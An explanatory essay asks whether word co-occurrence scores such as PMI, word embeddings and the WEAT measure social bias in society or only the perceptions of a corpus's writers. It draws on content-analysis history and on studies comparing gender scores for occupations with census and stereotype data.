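# Does word co-occurrence in text measure social bias, or only the perceptions of the people who wrote the text?

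## What do word co-occurrence measures count?

Word co-occurrence methods in computational linguistics count how often words appear near each other in large collections of text. They build on a proposal made in the 1950s by linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth that words with similar neighbours have similar meanings. Researchers now also use these counts to study stereotypes, meaning beliefs or associations that link a social group with a trait or role, whether or not they are accurate. If "nurse" appears near "she" much more often than near "he", they treat the imbalance as a sign of a gender stereotype.

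Researchers disagree about whose stereotype word co-occurrence captures, and about what follows from it. Critics make the author-perception argument, that the counts show only how the writers of the texts see or describe a group, not how society treats it. The term "social bias" makes the dispute harder to settle because it covers stereotypes, prejudice (a negative attitude towards a group) and unequal treatment. It can also include systemic bias, in which institutions, rules and shared practices put a group at a disadvantage whether or not any individual is prejudiced. Because the measures count words rather than any of these things directly, this section first explains how the counts are calculated.

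### Windows and pointwise mutual information

Two words co-occur when they appear within a set distance of each other. To count co-occurrences, a program goes through a corpus, a collection of texts gathered for analysis. English Wikipedia is a common choice. At each word, the program looks at a context window, a fixed number of words on either side. *Embeddings*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's (2025) textbook on language processing, uses a window of four words each way. In the phrase "followed by cherry pie, a traditional dessert", the window around "cherry" includes "pie", so the program adds one to the count for that pair.

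The width of the window changes which words are measured as similar. Jurafsky and Martin describe an experiment on "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter novels. With two words on each side, the most similar words were the names of other fictional schools. With five, they were characters and other words from the Harry Potter books. Grammar does not affect the count. With the wider window, "The nurse said she was tired" and "She sued the nurse" each add one to the count for "she" and "nurse", although only the first is likely to be about a female nurse.

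Raw totals mislead, because some words are common everywhere. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. The textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* gives the formula as

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

Here P(w, c) is the share of windows that contain both words, and P(w) and P(c) are the shares that contain each one. If the two words occurred independently, P(w, c) would equal P(w) times P(c). The fraction therefore compares how often the words appear together with how often they would by chance. A PMI of 0 means they appear together exactly as often as expected by chance, each additional point doubles the fraction, and a negative value means they appear together less often than expected.

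Take an invented corpus of 1,000,000 windows, with "nurse" in 1,000 of them.

| | "she" | "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Windows containing the pronoun | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Windows shared with "nurse", expected by chance | 100 | 150 |
| Windows shared with "nurse", actual | 250 | 90 |
| Actual divided by expected | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| PMI (base-2 logarithm of the ratio) | 1.32 | −0.74 |

Subtracting one PMI from the other gives 2.06. This difference is an association score, meaning any number computed from a corpus that measures how strongly a group word is linked to a trait or role.

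The overall frequency of "nurse" cancels in the subtraction, so the gap is the logarithm of a ratio, as Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021) show in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*. The ratio is the chance of finding "nurse" near "she" (250 in 100,000) divided by the chance of finding it near "he" (90 in 150,000). This comes to 4.17, and its base-2 logarithm is 2.06. Valentini and colleagues ran the calculation on a 2014 copy of English Wikipedia, with eight female words and eight male words in place of the two pronouns. "Nurse" was 3.73 times as likely to appear near the female words as near the male words, which would be a gap of 1.90 on the base-2 scale. This ratio compares the rates at which "nurse" appears in the windows around the two sets of words. It does not mean that 3.73 women work as nurses for every man, or even that Wikipedia mentions female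 and male nurses in that proportion.

The score's margin of error is easy to compute because the score comes from plain counts. Valentini and colleagues' method gives a standard error of roughly √(1/250 + 1/90), or 0.12, for the natural logarithm of the ratio. The 95% range for the ratio is therefore about 3.3 to 5.3. A corpus a tenth the size with the same proportions would produce the same score of 2.06, but the range would be 1.9 to 8.9. The range accounts only for chance variation in the counts, not for the choice of texts, so the same counts from a collection of hospital romances would give the same range.

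PMI is least reliable at its extremes. Rare words tend to score too high. Suppose a surname appears in four of the million windows, and two of them happen to contain "she". Its PMI with "she" is 2.32, well above that of "nurse", based on only two windows. Negative values are also unreliable when counts are small. If two words each appear once in a million windows, we would expect them to co-occur by chance once in a million million windows, so only an enormous corpus could show that they co-occur less often than that. Many researchers therefore use positive PMI, which replaces every negative value with zero. In the nurse example, this would turn −0.74 into 0 and shrink the gap from 2.06 to 1.32 without any change in the text.

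### Direct and indirect co-occurrence

Everything so far concerns direct, or first-order, co-occurrence, in which two words appear near each other. Words can also be associated indirectly, by having similar neighbours, which linguists call second-order co-occurrence. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "wrote" is a first-order associate of "book" and "poem", which often appear near it, and a second-order associate of "said", which appears in similar sentences. "Nurse" and "she" can be associated indirectly because both appear near "midwife" and "matron", even if they never appear near each other.

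To compare two words by their neighbours, a program first makes a list, called a vector, of each word's counts with every other word. With only three neighbours, "pie", "data" and "computer", the Wikipedia counts in *Embeddings* are 442, 8 and 2 for "cherry"; 5, 1,683 and 1,670 for "digital"; and 5, 3,982 and 3,325 for "information". The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Without the division, common words would look similar to everything because their counts are large. The cosine is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have no neighbours in common; it can go down to −1 if the lists contain negative numbers. It is 0.996 for "digital" and "information", and 0.018 for "cherry"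 and "information".

An indirect score can reflect much that has little to do with gender. *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence* (Rekabsaz, West and colleagues, 2018) breaks such scores down to find which neighbouring words contribute most. For "nurse", the female association came mainly from "midwife", "nurse" itself, "matron", "nursing" and "Filipina", while the male association came from words such as "enlisted", "surgeon" and "sergeant". "Physician" also had a female association, and "midwife" and "nurse" were its two largest sources. So part of the apparent link between physicians and women is a link between physicians and other medical jobs, which are in turn linked with women.

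Rekabsaz and colleagues conclude that direct co-occurrence is more accurate than indirect measures, partly because it tracks employment figures more closely. That evidence supports this conclusion only if, as they explicitly assume, gender imbalance in text mirrors imbalance in the world. Indirect measures have an advantage when data are sparse. Valentini and colleagues acknowledge that a direct count misses associations the text expresses through synonyms, unless the researcher adds those synonyms to the word lists.

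### How embeddings combine the two

Full lists of neighbours are unwieldy, with tens of thousands of entries, most of them zero. A word embedding is a much shorter list, often of about 300 numbers, that a program learns from co-occurrences so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. The widely used program word2vec starts each word with random numbers and adjusts them as it works through the corpus, until they settle. When "apricot" appears near "jam", it moves the two words' numbers slightly closer together. It also picks random words, such as "matrix", and moves their numbers slightly away from those for "apricot". GloVe, another common method, uses the co-occurrence statistics of the whole corpus.

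Levy and Goldberg showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that skip-gram, the main version of word2vec, in effect compresses a large table of PMI values, each shifted by the same constant. But a word's 300 numbers cannot hold a separate value for every possible neighbour, and the compression gives similar numbers to words that have similar neighbours.

Schlechtweg, Oguz and Schulte im Walde (2019), in *Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling*, used invented words to test whether embeddings pick up indirect links between words. The words in one group shared no neighbours, but their neighbours did, as if "nurse" appeared only with "ward", "she" only with "kitchen", and "ward" and "kitchen" both with "clean". Lists of positive PMI values gave these words an average cosine of 0, the same as for words with no connection at all. Skip-gram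 embeddings gave them a cosine of 1.0, against 0.21 for the unconnected words. An embedding can therefore give two words similar vectors because a chain of other words links them, even if they never appear in the same passage.

Embeddings have a drawback for research on stereotypes. Valentini and colleagues point out that a researcher cannot tell from an embedding whether an association comes from words that appear near each other in the text or from longer chains of co-occurrence through other words. With a direct count, the researcher can pull out the 250 windows and read them.

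### The Word Embedding Association Test

The best-known association score built on embeddings is adapted from a psychology test, the Implicit Association Test (IAT). Participants see words one at a time and sort them as quickly as possible with two buttons. In one round, one button is for flowers and pleasant words, and the other is for insects and unpleasant words. In another round, flowers share a button with unpleasant words, and insects with pleasant ones. People who associate flowers with pleasantness sort faster when flowers share a button with pleasant words. The test measures this difference in speed, though psychologists dispute what it shows about the person.

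*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced a version of the IAT for text, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It uses the cosine between two words instead of reaction time. The researcher supplies two lists of target words, such as male names and female names, and two lists of attribute words, such as career words ("salary", "office") and family words ("wedding", "home"). Here is the calculation for four names, with invented cosines.

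1. For each name, take its average cosine with the career words and subtract its average cosine with the family words. Say this gives John 0.10, Paul 0.02, Lisa 0.02 and Amy −0.06. A positive number means the name is closer to career.
2. Average the results within each group. The male names come to 0.06 and the female names to −0.02, a difference of 0.08.
3. Divide by the standard deviation of all four results, which is 0.057. The effect size is 1.41.

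Because the last step divides by the spread among names, a WEAT effect size measures how cleanly the two groups of names separate relative to that spread, not how large the difference in cosine is. If every number in step 1 were ten times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.41. It reaches its maximum of 2 when all the names within each group have the same score and the two groups differ, even slightly. In this example, the effect size is far above 0.8, which psychologists conventionally call large, even though Paul and Lisa tie.

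To test significance, the program pools the male and female names, splits them into two equal groups in other ways, and checks how often this gives a bigger difference than the original split by gender. With eight male and eight female names, there are 12,870 possible splits.

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to GloVe embeddings trained with a ten-word window on 840 billion words and symbols from the web. They took their word lists from published IATs but dropped some names that were too rare in the corpus. For flowers and insects paired with pleasant and unpleasant words, the effect size was 1.35 for 32 people who took the IAT and 1.50 for the embeddings. For European American and African American names paired with pleasant and unpleasant words, it was 1.17 for 26 people and 1.41 for the embeddings. For male and female names paired with career and family words, it was 0.72 for about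 39,000 people and 1.81 for the embeddings.

Caliskan and colleagues warn that the two kinds of effect size in that last pair do not have the same interpretation, because the "subjects" in a WEAT are words and not people. The pair therefore does not show that the web is more than twice as stereotyped as the people who took the test. The comparison does provide impressive evidence of agreement in direction, since they replicated every stereotype they tested. However, all eight of the IAT findings were cases in which people had already shown a clear association, so the results are weaker evidence on whether the method would find no association where people have none.

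### What a score might reflect

Caliskan and colleagues sort the imprints they found in text into three kinds. Some are morally neutral, like the pleasantness of flowers. Some are problematic, like the associations with race or gender. Others are "veridical", or true to the facts, and reflect how women and men are actually distributed across occupations or first names. This sorting relies on knowledge from outside the test, because the scores don't show whether an association is harmful. The scores for flowers (1.50) and for European American names (1.41) are nearly the same. CITP, Princeton's technology-policy centre, announced the research in a blog post, *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines*, which concedes that algorithms have no good way of telling prejudices, facts and innocuous associations apart.

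A score also can't show who holds an association. In a draft of the paper, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) cautioned that the result resembles an average over everyone who wrote the corpus and doesn't show how the writers differ. PMI is the same whether the 250 windows containing both "nurse" and "she" come from 250 people who each made the link once or from one prolific novelist.

At least four things, which can operate together, could explain why those 250 windows contain "she" and only 90 contain "he". One is facts about society. If most nurses are women, accurate reports about nurses will contain "she" more often, whatever the reporters think of women or nursing. Another is the writers' beliefs, for example that nursing suits women better than men. Tom Welsh, a reader who commented on the Princeton post, understood the method this way, as an attempt to read the minds of the people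 who wrote the text.

Writers can also repeat an association that is common in their culture without believing it themselves. Someone who thinks men make equally good nurses may still write "she" for a nurse they have never met, because that is how they have always heard people talk. Writing habits alone can also shift the counts, since what people mention and how they phrase it are poor guides to what they think is typical or right. In the same comment thread, Harald Korneliussen gave the example of a text that rants against the association between men and programming. It uses those words close together, so it would probably strengthen the association in any embedding trained on it.

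## What is the argument that texts show only their authors' perceptions?

Whatever explains the 250 windows that contain both "nurse" and "she", someone had to write them. Facts about who works in hospitals enter a corpus only when a person puts them into words. The author-perception argument starts from this point:

1. Some people write the texts in a corpus, and others do not.
2. Those who write choose what to mention, and they describe it from their own standpoint.
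3. An association score adds only arithmetic to the texts, so it inherits both the selection of writers and their standpoint.
4. Therefore the score shows the writers' view.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, though how much the writers differ from everyone else varies by corpus. The third holds for both PMI and the WEAT. Suppose 70% of the nurses in a town are women, but the local newspaper writes about nurses only when they win bravery awards, and most of the winners are men. A score calculated from that newspaper will probably link nursing with men, and refining the formula will not recover the 70% figure.

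Critics draw a weak or a strong conclusion from step 4. The weak conclusion is that a score does not measure society directly, and the strong one is that it provides no information about society.

The weak version of the argument follows from its premises. The strong version also needs the premise, which its supporters rarely state, that writers' perceptions do not depend on what society is like. If writers' perceptions do depend on society, the score gives some indirect information about society, just as a jury can learn about a robbery from a witness who can report only what they perceived.

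A score is evidence for a fact if the score is more likely when the fact is true than when it is false. Suppose women are 90% of nurses in one kind of country and 50% in another, and that 80% of corpora from the first kind link "nurse" strongly with women, compared with 40% from the second. Someone who thought the two kinds equally likely, and then saw a strong link in a corpus, should now put the odds at two to one in favour of the first kind. The link would not be evidence only if those shares of corpora were equal. The argument's missing premise is therefore that writers surrounded by female nurses are no more likely to write "she" than writers who meet as many men as women in the job. A reader can doubt that premise without thinking that writers are accurate.

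A critic can take a position between the two versions, that the writers' view may depend on society but in a way nobody knows, so nobody can infer what society is like from the score alone. This is much easier to defend, and it makes the dispute an empirical one that calls for outside benchmarks such as a census. The sociologist Carl Roberts, in *Text Analysis*, writes that authors' perspectives may alter how they present the facts, and that changes in their surroundings may alter those perspectives.

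### From experience to association to message

Researchers used co-occurrence to study writers' minds long before word embeddings existed. In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood developed contingency analysis, which identifies topics that a person mentions together more or less often than expected by chance. Suppose a patient in psychotherapy mentions his mother in 40% of the passages of a transcript and illness in 30%. If the topics were independent, both would appear in 12% of passages. Finding both in 25% would suggest that the patient links them, while finding both in 2% would suggest that he keeps them apart. Apart from the logarithm, this is the same comparison as PMI.

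Psychologists were as interested in low co-occurrence figures as in high ones. *Content Analysis*, an encyclopedia article, illustrates Osgood's method with a patient who dissociates thoughts of his mother from thoughts of homosexuality. Positive PMI would miss that finding because it ignores negative values.

The purpose of Osgood's method was to show an author's associations, whereas critics of association scores object that this is what texts show. Unlike most users of large corpora, a therapist also knows whose associations are in the transcript.

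The inference depends on two claims. Things that a person experiences together become associated in the person's mind, and things associated in the mind then appear together in what the person says or writes. Osgood and Anderson (1957) studied the whole sequence, from experience to association to message, in *Certain Relations among Experienced Contingencies, Associative Structure, and Contingencies in Encoded Messages*.

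The chain matters to the author-perception argument because it begins outside the writer's head. To the extent that it holds, the messages carry traces of what the writer has experienced, and the missing premise of the strong version is false. But that experience includes novels and films. Someone who has never entered a hospital may have encountered hundreds of female nurses in them, and the chain holds equally well for those encounters, so the traces may come from other people's texts.

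### Signs of a state or tools for moving an audience

The second link assumes that what people write reflects their own associations. This assumption was a central issue at a 1955 conference in Monticello, Illinois, on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts for research. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool summarised the discussions in *Trends in content analysis today* (1959). According to the sociologist Gilbert Shapiro, in a chapter of *Text Analysis for the Social Sciences* (Roberts, 1997), the problem arose because people sometimes deceive. The psychologist George Mahl therefore distinguished representational uses of language, in which words express the speaker's state, from instrumental uses, in which the speaker chooses words for their effect on someone else. A patient who says "I'm frightened" may be frightened or may want the doctor to stay longer, and a count of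 the word "frightened" would be the same in both cases.

The question mattered in practice because content analysis had developed partly through the study of propaganda. According to *Content Analysis*, the political scientist Harold Lasswell and his associates spent part of the Second World War counting how often key symbols, such as "democracy" and "Hitler", appeared in a favourable, unfavourable or neutral light. A government that repeatedly calls its enemy weak may believe it, or may know that the public has good reason to worry and be trying to calm it.

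In step 4 of the author-perception argument, including the weak version, a critic infers the writers' view from an association score by assuming that their words match their view. That assumption needs evidence just as much as the step from a score to society does. For example, a leaflet that tries to recruit men into nursing might put "he" next to "nurse" in every paragraph because its writers think that most people picture a nurse as a woman. The score would link nursing with men, even though the writers think most people link it with women.

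The terms of the dispute are confusing because the participants used them differently. Osgood called his own approach "representational", meaning that the analyst tries to represent the structure of thought in a message. Shapiro later used "instrumental" for any analysis that treats words as symptoms of something the author did not intend to communicate. Association scores are instrumental in Shapiro's sense, because Wikipedia's contributors, for example, did not intend to communicate how strongly they link nursing with women.

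Shapiro objects that such methods can mistake attention for opinion. His example is a 1966 study by Namenwirth and Brewer, who measured agreement among *The New York Times*, *The Times* of London, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* and *Le Monde* by how much attention their editorials gave to the same issues. Two newspapers that disagree may both write a lot about military affairs because their countries are in the middle of a strategic argument. A high co-occurrence count has the same weakness, since a rant against linking men with programming, as in the earlier example, also puts those words together.

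### Mirrors of life and mirrors of ideals

Sociologists of literature and the media have had a similar argument about "reflection". The encyclopedia article *Literature and Society* defines reflection theory as the view that literature is information about the behaviour and values of the society that produced it. Kitch (1997) found the same idea behind most early histories of women in the media, from the late 1960s to the mid-1970s. Those histories catalogued sexist stereotypes and took them to reflect women's real values and options.

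The sociologist Gaye Tuchman (1978), in *The Symbolic Annihilation of Women by the Mass Media*, made the more careful claim that the media represent a society's dominant values symbolically and do not portray the society literally. The typical television family of the 1950s had a mother, a father, two children and an upper-middle-class house in the suburbs. Most American families did not live like that, but it was the American ideal. Tuchman argued that television reflects such ideals because commercial stations sell their audiences' attention to advertisers and therefore make programmes that fit what large audiences already value. She added that the planners mostly share those values without noticing.

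By Tuchman's figures, men were 68% of the characters in American prime-time drama in 1952 and 74% in 1973. Women were 51% of the population and well over 40% of the workforce. Anyone who used television as a census would have been badly wrong, but Tuchman used the gap as evidence that television conveyed to viewers that women did not matter much, which she called "symbolic annihilation".

The gap alone does not show whose values were responsible. If advertising were the main cause, public television should have treated women differently from commercial television. Tuchman reports that Muriel Cantor found the same message about women on both, although public television's children's programmes included a higher proportion of adult women. This counts against a purely commercial explanation, but it does not separate the public's values from those of the people who make television, who might have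 similar assumptions whoever pays them. Tuchman also allowed for a delay, since values may change more slowly than working lives.

Other sociologists criticized the idea that literature mirrors society. *Literature and Society* calls reflection "a metaphor, not a theory", because literature magnifies some parts of reality, misrepresents others and ignores most. It credits Wendy Griswold's 1981 work with showing that publishing conditions, such as copyright law, help explain which books are on the market. Until 1891, American law gave foreign authors no copyright, so a publisher could print an English novel without paying its author. A change in such a law can change which novels a country publishes, and therefore the word counts in a corpus of those novels, even if the views of writers and readers stay the same.

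The selection can also be too narrow to represent a culture's taste. Scholars did not rate early American novels highly as art, but long defended them as documents of the culture of their time. *From Aesthetics to Political Criticism* objects that there were few of these novels and that European fiction was everywhere in the colonies and the early republic. A corpus of American novels would leave out much of what Americans read at the time.

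These criticisms weaken the claim that texts show only their authors' perceptions as much as they weaken reflection theory, because copyright law and publishers' decisions about what to print also influence which texts exist and what they say.

### What historians do with a partial source

Historians have worked with selective and self-interested documents for centuries, and they call the necessary checks source criticism. Before relying on a document, they ask who wrote it, when, for whom and why, and how the writer could have known what it reports. *Content Analysis* similarly advises researchers to reconstruct the process that produced their data. What someone writes in a diary, for example, may depend on whether they expect others to read it.

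Shapiro and his co-author John Markoff use a distinction from survey research to explain why a source's usefulness depends on the question. People are informants when an interviewer asks their age, because they pass on a fact they know, but Americans asked for their views on Bosnia are respondents, because their answers are evidence about Americans. Writers can be either. Charles Tilly, Roberto Franzosi and Susan Olzak treated the writers of reports as informants to study conflicts such as strikes and ethnic violence. For that purpose, a reporter's politics matter only as a possible source of error, for instance if left-wing and right-wing papers attribute different slogans to the same demonstrators.

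In these terms, the author-perception argument is that all writers are respondents. The work on strikes and violence is a good reason to reject that as a general claim about texts. The claim is more plausible for co-occurrence counts, because counting discards much of what an informant reports, such as who sued whom.

Some inferences from texts to society are more reliable than others. Shapiro and Markoff discuss researchers who used child-rearing manuals to measure how parents raised their children. Jay Mechling objected in 1975 that the manuals were the product of "childrearing manual-writing values". Parents often did not follow the advice, and if they had already been doing what the experts recommended, the experts would have had little reason to write. A text can therefore be systematically related to behaviour and still suggest the opposite of what people did.

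The other case is the historian David Hackett Fischer's 1977 study of family portraits. Around 1800, painters stopped showing the father standing over a seated family and began to show everyone standing or everyone seated. Fischer took this as a sign that older people were losing status. Shapiro and Markoff thought the idea, on its own, was clever but probably wrong. They accepted it because so much else changed at about the same time. New England towns stopped seating people at meetings by age, the first laws forcing judges to retire appeared, and people who had exaggerated their ages to census-takers began to understate them. The portraits still reflected the painters' standpoint, but independent evidence supported Fischer's reading of them.

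Shapiro and Markoff also hold that researchers must work out, and tell their readers, whose views a text represents. They studied the *cahiers de doléances*, the lists of grievances that assemblies across France drew up in 1789, and they warn against treating these as the views of an undifferentiated France. But people who could not read took part in many of the meetings that discussed, amended and approved the lists. The first premise of the author-perception argument, that some people write and others do not, is true of who physically wrote the *cahiers*, but knowing who wrote them doesn't reliably show whose complaints they contain.

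### Perceptions as social facts

One reply to the argument is to accept its conclusion. Even if an association score shows only how writers perceive a group, writers are members of society, and their beliefs about nurses are as much a fact about that society as the number of nurses it employs. If a score shows that the writers of a corpus associate nursing with women, those writers hold a stereotype, which is one kind of social bias. A score can therefore measure only perceptions and still measure social bias. This does not hold if "social bias" means unequal treatment or systemic bias, which a writer's belief does not establish.

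Some researchers want to study the writers' standpoint itself. Moodie, in *Using Fiction Sociologically*, defends fiction as a rich source of data about culturally patterned emotions and evaluations that are hard to study in other ways. A short story may be good evidence of what its author expected readers to find shameful, even if it is useless for estimating how many marriages end in divorce.

The reply is weaker when researchers extend it from the writers to everyone else. Shapiro and Markoff see two possible grounds for inferring an audience's views from a text. The text may influence readers so strongly that they come to share its outlook, which Shapiro and Markoff think requires very powerful communication. More often, readers influence the text, because publishers produce more of what sells. Louis Schneider and Sanford Dornbusch relied on popularity in this way in their 1958 study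 of 46 works of American inspirational literature from an 80-year period. *Content Analysis* notes that they chose best sellers to make sure people had read the books.

A newspaper's sales don't reliably show whether its readers agree with it. Shapiro and Markoff point out that for many years the *Daily News* was the most widely read newspaper in New York City, yet the city's voters usually rejected the candidates and causes its editorials recommended. Many readers probably bought it for the comics, scandals and sport.

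## How closely do the scores match facts about society?

If writers' perceptions depend on what society is like, association scores should at least roughly match independent data about society. Researchers usually check this with jobs, because governments publish women's share of each occupation and many job titles are ordinary words. They report a correlation, r, which is 1 when the scores and the official figures lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no straight-line relationship. Its square, r², is the proportion of the variation in one that the other accounts for.

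### Occupations and first names

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), a draft of the paper that introduced the WEAT, also adapts the test to score single words. To score "nurse", the program takes the difference between the word's average cosines with eight female and eight male words, as in the first step of the WEAT, and divides it by the standard deviation of all 16 cosines. Across 50 occupations, the correlation between these scores and women's share of the workers, taken from 2015 US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, was 0.90 (r² = 0.81).

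The test was repeated with 50 first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly, Jamie and Casey. The scores correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of people with each name in the 1990 census who were women.

The result for names is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the author-perception argument. Someone who writes "she" near "Jamie" is usually referring to a particular woman named Jamie, and few writers have a view about what percentage of Jamies are women. In Shapiro and Markoff's terms, the writers are informants, and the embedding combines their reports. Jobs are less clear, because someone who writes "she" about an unnamed nurse may be relying on a stereotype.

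The choice of words probably raised both correlations. Official job titles often have several words, but these embeddings have vectors only for single words, so Caliskan-Islam and colleagues shortened titles such as "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and dropped those they could not shorten. They also removed the 20% of names whose vectors were least similar to those of other names, to avoid names such as "Will" that are also ordinary words. Both steps are sensible, but they remove cases in which the method would probably do badly.

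A correlation also doesn't measure the overall level of the scores. If every occupation's score shifted towards men by the same amount, r would still be 0.90.

### A century of text and the census

In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) averaged the vectors of 20 female words and, separately, 20 male words. They then measured how much closer each occupation's vector was to one average than to the other. In embeddings trained on Google News, these scores had an r² of 0.499 with women's share of occupations in 2015, and 0.595 when only professional occupations, such as nurse, engineer and judge, were included. Occupations with equal numbers of women and men had scores close to neutral.

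For earlier periods, the study used a separate embedding for each decade from 1910 to 1990, trained on Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English. The fit was much looser, with an r² of at least 0.123 in every decade. The scores also had a constant tilt towards men, so that even occupations with equal numbers of women and men were closer to the male words. Writers may have pictured these workers as men, but the old habit of writing "he" for a person of unknown gender could have the same effect.

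The tilt depends on whether one predicts the scores from the workforce or the workforce from the scores. In a preprint with the same title, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) used the scores to predict the logarithm of the odds that a worker is a woman, and found that a neutral score went with a roughly balanced workforce. Both results can be true when the fit is loose. Even if balanced jobs tend to score as male, jobs with neutral scores are still about balanced on average, because mostly male jobs are more numerous and chance variation moves enough of them up to neutral to offset the mostly female jobs there.

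The relationship changed little over time. A single regression line fitted to all nine decades had an r² of 0.236, compared with 0.298 when the model also adjusted for the decade. Garg and colleagues conclude that a given score corresponds to about the same percentage of women in any decade, though this is true only on average. The preprint's regression for Google News, which fits better than the historical ones, implies that an occupation with a neutral score could be anywhere from about 10% to 88% women (a 95% range). A score is therefore a poor guide to any single occupation, even when scores across many occupations follow the census fairly well.

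The fit also varies widely between embeddings. In the preprint, Garg and colleagues found an r² of only 0.127 with GloVe embeddings trained on a web crawl, and 0.085 with those trained on Wikipedia and news reports. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had also used GloVe and a web crawl, but their r² was 0.81. Since the training method and type of text were the same, much of the gap probably comes from the choice of occupations, the scoring formula and the scale for women's share. It is therefore risky to quote any one of these figures as the degree to which text matches the workforce.

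For ethnic groups, Garg and colleagues replaced the gendered words with lists of 20 surnames and compared the scores with each group's share of the workers in each occupation in 2010, relative to White workers. The r² was 0.279 for Hispanic workers and 0.065 for Asian workers. They could not run the comparison for Black workers because Black and White Americans share too many surnames.

The result for Asian workers is only just statistically significant (p = 0.041). The Asian surnames were mostly Chinese, and the ten occupations closest to them included "professor", "physicist" and "chemist", which fit an American stereotype, but also "official" and "secretary". The last two may well come from news about politicians in Asia, who are not counted in American workforce figures.

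### Workforce shares and stereotype ratings

Occupations with more women are usually also stereotyped as more female, so scores that match the census could really be matching the stereotype. To separate the two, Garg and colleagues used ratings from American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers had judged whether each occupation was stereotypically associated with women or men. For the occupations with both kinds of data, the Google News scores had an r² of 0.655 with the ratings and 0.452 with workforce shares.

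They then checked whether the scores and the ratings departed from the workforce figures in the same way. They drew the straight line that best predicts an occupation's score from its share of women, and recorded each occupation's residual, which is how far it fell above or below the line. They did the same for the ratings, and the two sets of residuals correlated at 0.811. Occupations whose scores were more female than expected from their share of women also tended to have ratings that were more female than expected.

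A partial correlation expresses the same idea. It measures how closely two things go together once a third is held constant. Write S for the scores, R for the ratings and W for women's share of the workforce. The partial correlation between scores and ratings, with shares held constant, is

[ r(S,R) − r(S,W) × r(R,W) ] / √[ (1 − r(S,W)²) × (1 − r(R,W)²) ]

The square roots of 0.655 and 0.452 give r(S,R) = 0.809 and r(S,W) = 0.672. Garg and colleagues do not give the correlation between ratings and shares. If it is 0.7, the partial correlation between scores and ratings with shares held constant is 0.339 / 0.529, or 0.64. Swapping R and W in the formula gives the partial correlation between scores and shares with ratings held constant, 0.106 / 0.419, or 0.25. Other assumed values for the correlation between ratings and shares give the following results.

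| Assumed correlation between ratings and shares | Scores and ratings, shares held constant | Scores and shares, ratings held constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.07 |

The link with ratings is strong on all three assumptions, while the link with shares could be substantial or almost nothing.

Two of the published figures, 0.811 and 0.64, should be equal, because the correlation between the two sets of residuals is by definition the partial correlation between scores and ratings. A partial correlation of 0.811 would require the ratings and workforce shares to correlate at about 0.38 or 0.96. The lower value would imply a partial correlation of 0.68 for workforce shares, which would make them an important influence in their own right. The 0.811 is also almost identical to the ordinary correlation between scores and ratings, 0.809, though this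 may be a coincidence.

In the preprint, Garg and colleagues reported an r² of 0.66 for ratings and 0.41 for shares, and a correlation of 0.65 between the residuals. These figures are consistent with one another, and together they imply that ratings and shares correlate at about 0.8 and that the partial correlation for shares is close to zero. The preprint also includes a regression on both ratings and shares, which the main text of the published article omits. In that regression, ratings remained a significant predictor of the scores and shares did not (p > 0.2). For these reasons, 0.65 is the safer figure to rely on.

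This is good evidence that the scores reflect more than the makeup of the workforce. If writers only recorded who did each job, and the census described the same workers, the ratings would add little to the workforce figures. But the workforce figures cover the United States in 2015, while the news articles come from several years, so the two do not describe quite the same workers. Words with more than one meaning also distort the scores. The preprint lists "secretary" among the jobs whose scores were most male relative to their workforces, probably because news reports so often mention secretaries of state and defence. "Sailor" and "judge" were among those with unexpectedly female scores, which fits no familiar stereotype. Such errors make workforce shares look less important than they are.

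The test also cannot show that the facts had no influence. Suppose people form stereotypes by seeing who does which job, and then write in line with those stereotypes. The workforce would then affect the scores, but only through the stereotypes. Holding the ratings constant would remove that influence, and the partial correlation for shares would be about zero. The same result would appear if the stereotypes came from films and had nothing to do with the workforce.

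Language could also have influenced the raters, who had spent their lives reading and hearing it like everyone else. Garg and colleagues add that people on Mechanical Turk may not represent the American population.

The more accurate people's perceptions are, the more a measure of them reveals about the facts, and sometimes perceptions are very accurate. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) includes a survey about gender and domestic activities in the United States, Nigeria, Kenya and India. Across eight comparisons, the answers correlated at 0.94 with outside data such as household surveys. Eight comparisons are few, but an association score that captured perceptions like these would also be a good guide to behaviour.

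The scores matched stereotype ratings less closely for personality traits. Garg and colleagues also compared their historical embeddings with ratings of 230 adjectives, such as "headstrong" and "fickle", from 1977 and 1990. The scores correlated with the ratings in both periods, but with r² values as low as 0.095, so they were a weak measure even of these stereotypes.

### Direct counts and the job market

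These results all come from embeddings, which mix direct and indirect co-occurrence. Rekabsaz and colleagues compared the two on a 2017 copy of English Wikipedia, using US job statistics for one list of 40 occupations and another of 96. They calculated direct association from PMI tables and reconstructed it from embeddings. For indirect association, they used average cosines, as in the WEAT. The table shows how each measure correlates with the share of women in each job.

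| Source of the scores | Type of association | 40 occupations | 96 occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive PMI | Direct | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Positive PMI | Indirect | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Skip-gram | Direct | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Skip-gram | Indirect | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| GloVe | Direct | 0.57 | 0.52 |
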